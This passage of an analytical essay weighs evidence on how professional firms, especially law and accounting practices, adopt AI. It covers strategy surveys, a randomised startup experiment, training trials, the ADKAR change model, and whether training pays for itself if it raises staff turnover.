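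Reinforcement keeps a lawyer from going back to her old habits. A bonus based on billed hours would push her back towards them. Thomson Reuters advises leaders to ask people what they now do differently instead of counting how many have logged in. This is good advice, since a lawyer can open an AI tool every morning without changing how she works.

### Does having a strategy improve results?

The main evidence for this advice is that AI has met or exceeded the expectations of 66% of professionals whose organisation has a named AI strategy, but only 22% of those whose organisation has no active one. Runyon treats this threefold difference as a reason for employers to let strategy drive their investments. For law firms, Thomson Reuters gives figures of 64% and 29%.

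Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the 22% comes from the 17% of respondents who reported no strategic direction, about 309 people, the margin of error would be about 5 points. It is also plausible that a strategy could help, by making clear which tasks AI is for and giving managers a reason to pay for training.

But a firm that writes a good AI strategy is probably good at other things too. It may have more money, better software and more responsive partners, so its staff might be just as pleased with AI without a written strategy.

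Success with AI could also come before the strategy. A tax practice might try an AI tool on a few returns, find that it works and then draw up a plan to use it everywhere. A practice whose trial fails may never write a plan.

Each respondent also gave both answers, and their opinion of AI may affect whether they notice a strategy at all. For example, an accountant who is disappointed with AI may have deleted the email announcing the firm's strategy and told Thomson Reuters that the firm has none, while a colleague who enjoys using AI has probably read the same email.

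AI is meeting expectations according to 66% of respondents at organisations with a strategy and 22% at those without one. Since 83% of respondents are already in the first group, that works out to about 59% of the whole sample (0.83 × 66% + 0.17 × 22%). Even if strategy caused the entire difference, giving the remaining organisations one would raise the overall share only to 66%. There may be more to gain at organisations that have a strategy but don't follow it, though the 66% and 22% figures can't be used to estimate how much.

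A randomised trial could separate these explanations. For example, 40 law firms could buy the same tools, and a random half could get help with their AI strategy in January while the rest waited until the following January. Random selection would spread rich and well-run firms across both groups, and firms would get the help before any success attributed to it. The researchers would know which firms had received help without asking the staff. They could compare how long contract reviews took, how much time firms wrote off and how many people resigned.

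A cheaper option would be to survey the same people in 2026 and 2027, and separately ask their employers when they adopted a strategy. If satisfaction rose more at organisations that adopted one between the surveys, long-standing wealth or good management would be a less likely explanation. But if a new managing partner brought in both a strategy and better software, researchers could still credit the strategy for an improvement the software caused.

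### An experiment with 515 startups

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) ran an experiment close to the ideal trial, but with 515 fast-growing startups. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that all the startups received access to leading AI models, credits to use them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

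Startups that saw the examples found 44% more uses for AI than those that did not, mainly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for workers did not change. Since both groups had the tools and the technical training, the differences must have come from what those that saw the examples learned about reorganising work.

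This is the strongest evidence for the claim that organisations need to change around AI. But the revenue figure overstates the typical benefit, because the gains were largest among the top tenth of startups. Some startups also began with almost no revenue. One went from none to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, which is less than a small law firm would normally earn in a month.

A startup can also change its whole way of working within a week, whereas a law firm may need agreement from 50 partners, and its clients may have to accept a new kind of bill. The experiment gave startups ideas from many parts of a business and encouraged them to look widely, so it is stronger evidence for redesigning work than for committing to a single direction. An employer also can't infer from higher revenue that its staff will stay.

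### Access, training and managers

Buying AI tools doesn't guarantee that people will use them. Among professionals with access to professional-grade AI, 18% don't use it, and among those with enterprise-level tools the share is 21%. The 3-point difference would be within the margin of error even with 1,000 people in each group. Some non-users may have work that AI can't help with, or may prefer another tool. Most people with access do use it, so an employer that has bought no AI tools should probably start by buying some.

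Access to AI seems to be more common than confidence in using it. Bloomberg Government's *We Trained 3,000 Lawyers in Generative AI. Here's What We Learned* (2026) describes a survey of 200 legal professionals in which more than 80% of legal teams reported broad access to AI, but fewer than a third said they were very confident using it for legal work. The writers run a training programme for lawyers and stand to gain from evidence of that gap.

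A randomised trial gives better evidence that training helps. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students an exam on spotting the legal problems in a set of facts. Some students had no AI, some could use a language model, and some had the same choice after about ten minutes of training. Training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. Students with training scored 0.27 grade points (about a third of a letter grade) higher than those with access alone. Access without training did not improve performance.

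That is a large effect for ten minutes of training, perhaps implausibly large. If the three groups were the same size, the 15-percentage-point rise in use was about eight students. If training helped only by persuading those eight to use AI, each would have had to gain about 1.8 grade points to raise the group's average by 0.27. Training may also have helped students who would have used AI anyway, but chance could have exaggerated the effect. Chen and Bao think the main benefit came from wider use, though their estimates are too uncertain to confirm this. Most students with training still chose not to use the model.

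EY found a much larger difference outside the classroom. Employees with at least 81 hours of AI training in a year said they saved 14 hours a week, compared with three for those with less than four hours of training. Only 12% had received at least 81 hours. The 11-hour difference, more than a quarter of a normal working week, is based on people's own estimates. Employers also probably give the most training to people whose jobs suit AI best, such as programmers, who would save more time than receptionists even without training.

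The people who do most of the routine work often get the least AI training. In ZipRecruiter's survey of workers, Tilo reports, 83.5% of senior leaders had access to it, compared with 46.4% of individual contributors (staff who don't manage anyone) and 45.3% of entry-level workers. ZipRecruiter's *More Jobs, Higher Bar* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 American employers, suggests a real shortage of training, although some junior staff may not know about courses that exist. While 57% of employers expect more from their workers because of AI, only 22% require AI training for everyone. Another 23% offer it to certain departments, 34% rely on optional resources and 17% provide nothing.

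A law firm might send its managing partner to a seminar on AI strategy while the associates who review contracts teach themselves. It might then conclude from the partner's enthusiasm that training had gone well. In the worker survey, 76.5% of senior leaders said AI had made their work more enjoyable, compared with 52.2% of all respondents.

The evidence that managers matter is weaker than the evidence on training. EY found that employees who were confident in their managers' AI skills reported better results. SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, found in *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026) that workers were more committed at organisations that were open about AI and built trust in their leaders. Good managers may well produce these results, but people who like their employer also tend to speak well of their boss. A firm could learn more by training a random half of its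 team leaders first and comparing their teams with the others six months later.

### The evidence on ADKAR

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA, 2026) surveyed 629 people at accounting firms of all sizes. Every size group ranked managing change from technology and AI as the issue likely to affect them most over the next five years. This concern explains the demand for frameworks such as ADKAR, but it doesn't help firms choose one.

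*Successful Organizational Change* (Stouten, Rousseau and De Cremer, 2018) reviewed seven popular models for managing change, including ADKAR, and found that researchers had directly studied only one, Harvard professor John Kotter's eight-step model. Thomson Reuters calls ADKAR "established", and it is popular, but at the time of the review nobody had tested whether organisations that followed its five steps did better than those that didn't.

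More recent health-care research uses the framework without filling that gap. *Change management in hospital digital transformation* adopts ADKAR because it focuses on individuals and is practical to apply. *The assessment of readiness to change among head managers*, a study of health centres in Makkah, Saudi Arabia, turned the five steps into 22 survey questions. The answers had a reliability score of 0.95 out of 1, meaning that managers who scored high on some questions tended to score high on the others. That consistency doesn't show whether managers who score well go on to handle change well.

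Some individual steps have better support. Stouten and colleagues cite research in which employees were 43% less likely to retaliate or resist a change if they received an explanation. If 30 people in a firm of 100 would otherwise have resisted, an explanation would reduce that to about 17. The explanation has to be clear and reasonable, though, and trust in management affects whether people accept it. The finding supports the honest conversation between the partner and the associate, provided the partner has a good reason to give.

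The review also points to a weakness at the start of the framework. Research supports diagnosing the problem carefully before announcing a solution, but Stouten and colleagues list Hiatt among the writers who don't mention diagnosis or assume that top managers already know what is wrong. An employer that skips this step could work hard on awareness and desire when its staff mainly lack a usable tool, which is the survey's most common explanation for a stalled strategy. The associate in the example might understand and support the plan but still not have access to the tool.

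Change can also harm workers. Stouten and colleagues mention a study of more than 90,000 workers in which organisational change led to greater use of stress-related medication. An employer that reorganises work for every new AI model could exhaust people before the new arrangements have time to help.

### Does training help people leave?

Training that makes people more useful to their employer can also make them more useful to competitors, so an employer may reasonably worry about paying for it. A course on the firm's filing system is of little use elsewhere, but an associate who learns to check AI-generated contract reviews can take that skill to any law firm.

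EY (2025) found that the most heavily trained employees were 55% more likely to leave, but it did not specify the comparison group. The figure also seems to describe intentions, because the survey measured willingness to quit within the next 12 months and did not record how many employees left. Across the survey, 29% were willing to quit. If EY compared the intensively trained group with everyone else, the shares would have been about 42% and 27%. Employers may also have given the most training to specialists whom recruiters were already calling.

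To keep trained staff, EY says employers should offer them better rewards, flexibility, good technology and career opportunities that use their new skills. This is sensible, though EY doesn't estimate how many people it would persuade to stay. More fundamentally, training can be worth the money even if it makes some people leave.

The table tests this using the associate's $600 hourly rate, 19% annual attrition among American associates and Thomson Reuters' $232,000 replacement cost. It assumes that 81 hours of training replace 81 hours of paid work. The second column applies the whole 55% to actual departures, which goes beyond EY's evidence.

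| Cost per associate in the first year | Training has no effect on leaving | Training raises departures by 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Hours not billed during training | $48,600 | $48,600 |
| Extra expected replacement cost | $0 | $24,200 |
| Total | $48,600 | $72,800 |
| Extra billed hours a week needed to cover it | 1.7 | 2.5 |

In the second case the firm would need about three hours a week instead of 2.5, because some trained associates would leave partway through the year. That is a little over a quarter of the 11-hour difference that EY found between the most and least trained employees. Training could pay for itself even if most of that difference had other causes, but only if the firm has paid work to fill the hours. A shorter course would risk much less.

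The case for training as a way to keep staff is weaker. The NALP Foundation's figures suggest that better courses would have prevented very few associate departures in 2025. Firms should probably train associates to get better work from them, and treat any improvement in retention as a bonus.

### People who want less AI

None of this will do much for staff who want less AI in their jobs. In ZipRecruiter's survey of workers, they outnumbered those who wanted more. Thomson Reuters recommends honest conversations with people who disagree with their organisation's direction, and support for building new skills. That could help an associate who is nervous about a tool she has never used, but it won't help one who knows the tool well and thinks it makes her work worse.

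SHRM found that 44% of workers who use AI describe their own output as "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality material. Pressure to use AI is greatest among entry-level and early-career staff, 45% of whom feel it. In ZipRecruiter's survey, about the same share of entry-level workers had access to training. Junior staff who have to use AI every day without having learned how may ask for less of it because they dislike the results, when better training would solve the problem, though a well-trained colleague with the same complaint may be right that the tool works poorly.

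The two groups need different remedies. A tax manager who wants more AI needs approved software and permission to use it on real work. Someone who wants less may need extra time for checking, the freedom to write client letters without AI, or a credible promise about job security.

An employer could start by asking its staff how much AI they want in their jobs and what stops it from helping them now. The answers should be anonymous, because people who use a forbidden chatbot or avoid the approved one are unlikely to say so under their own names.
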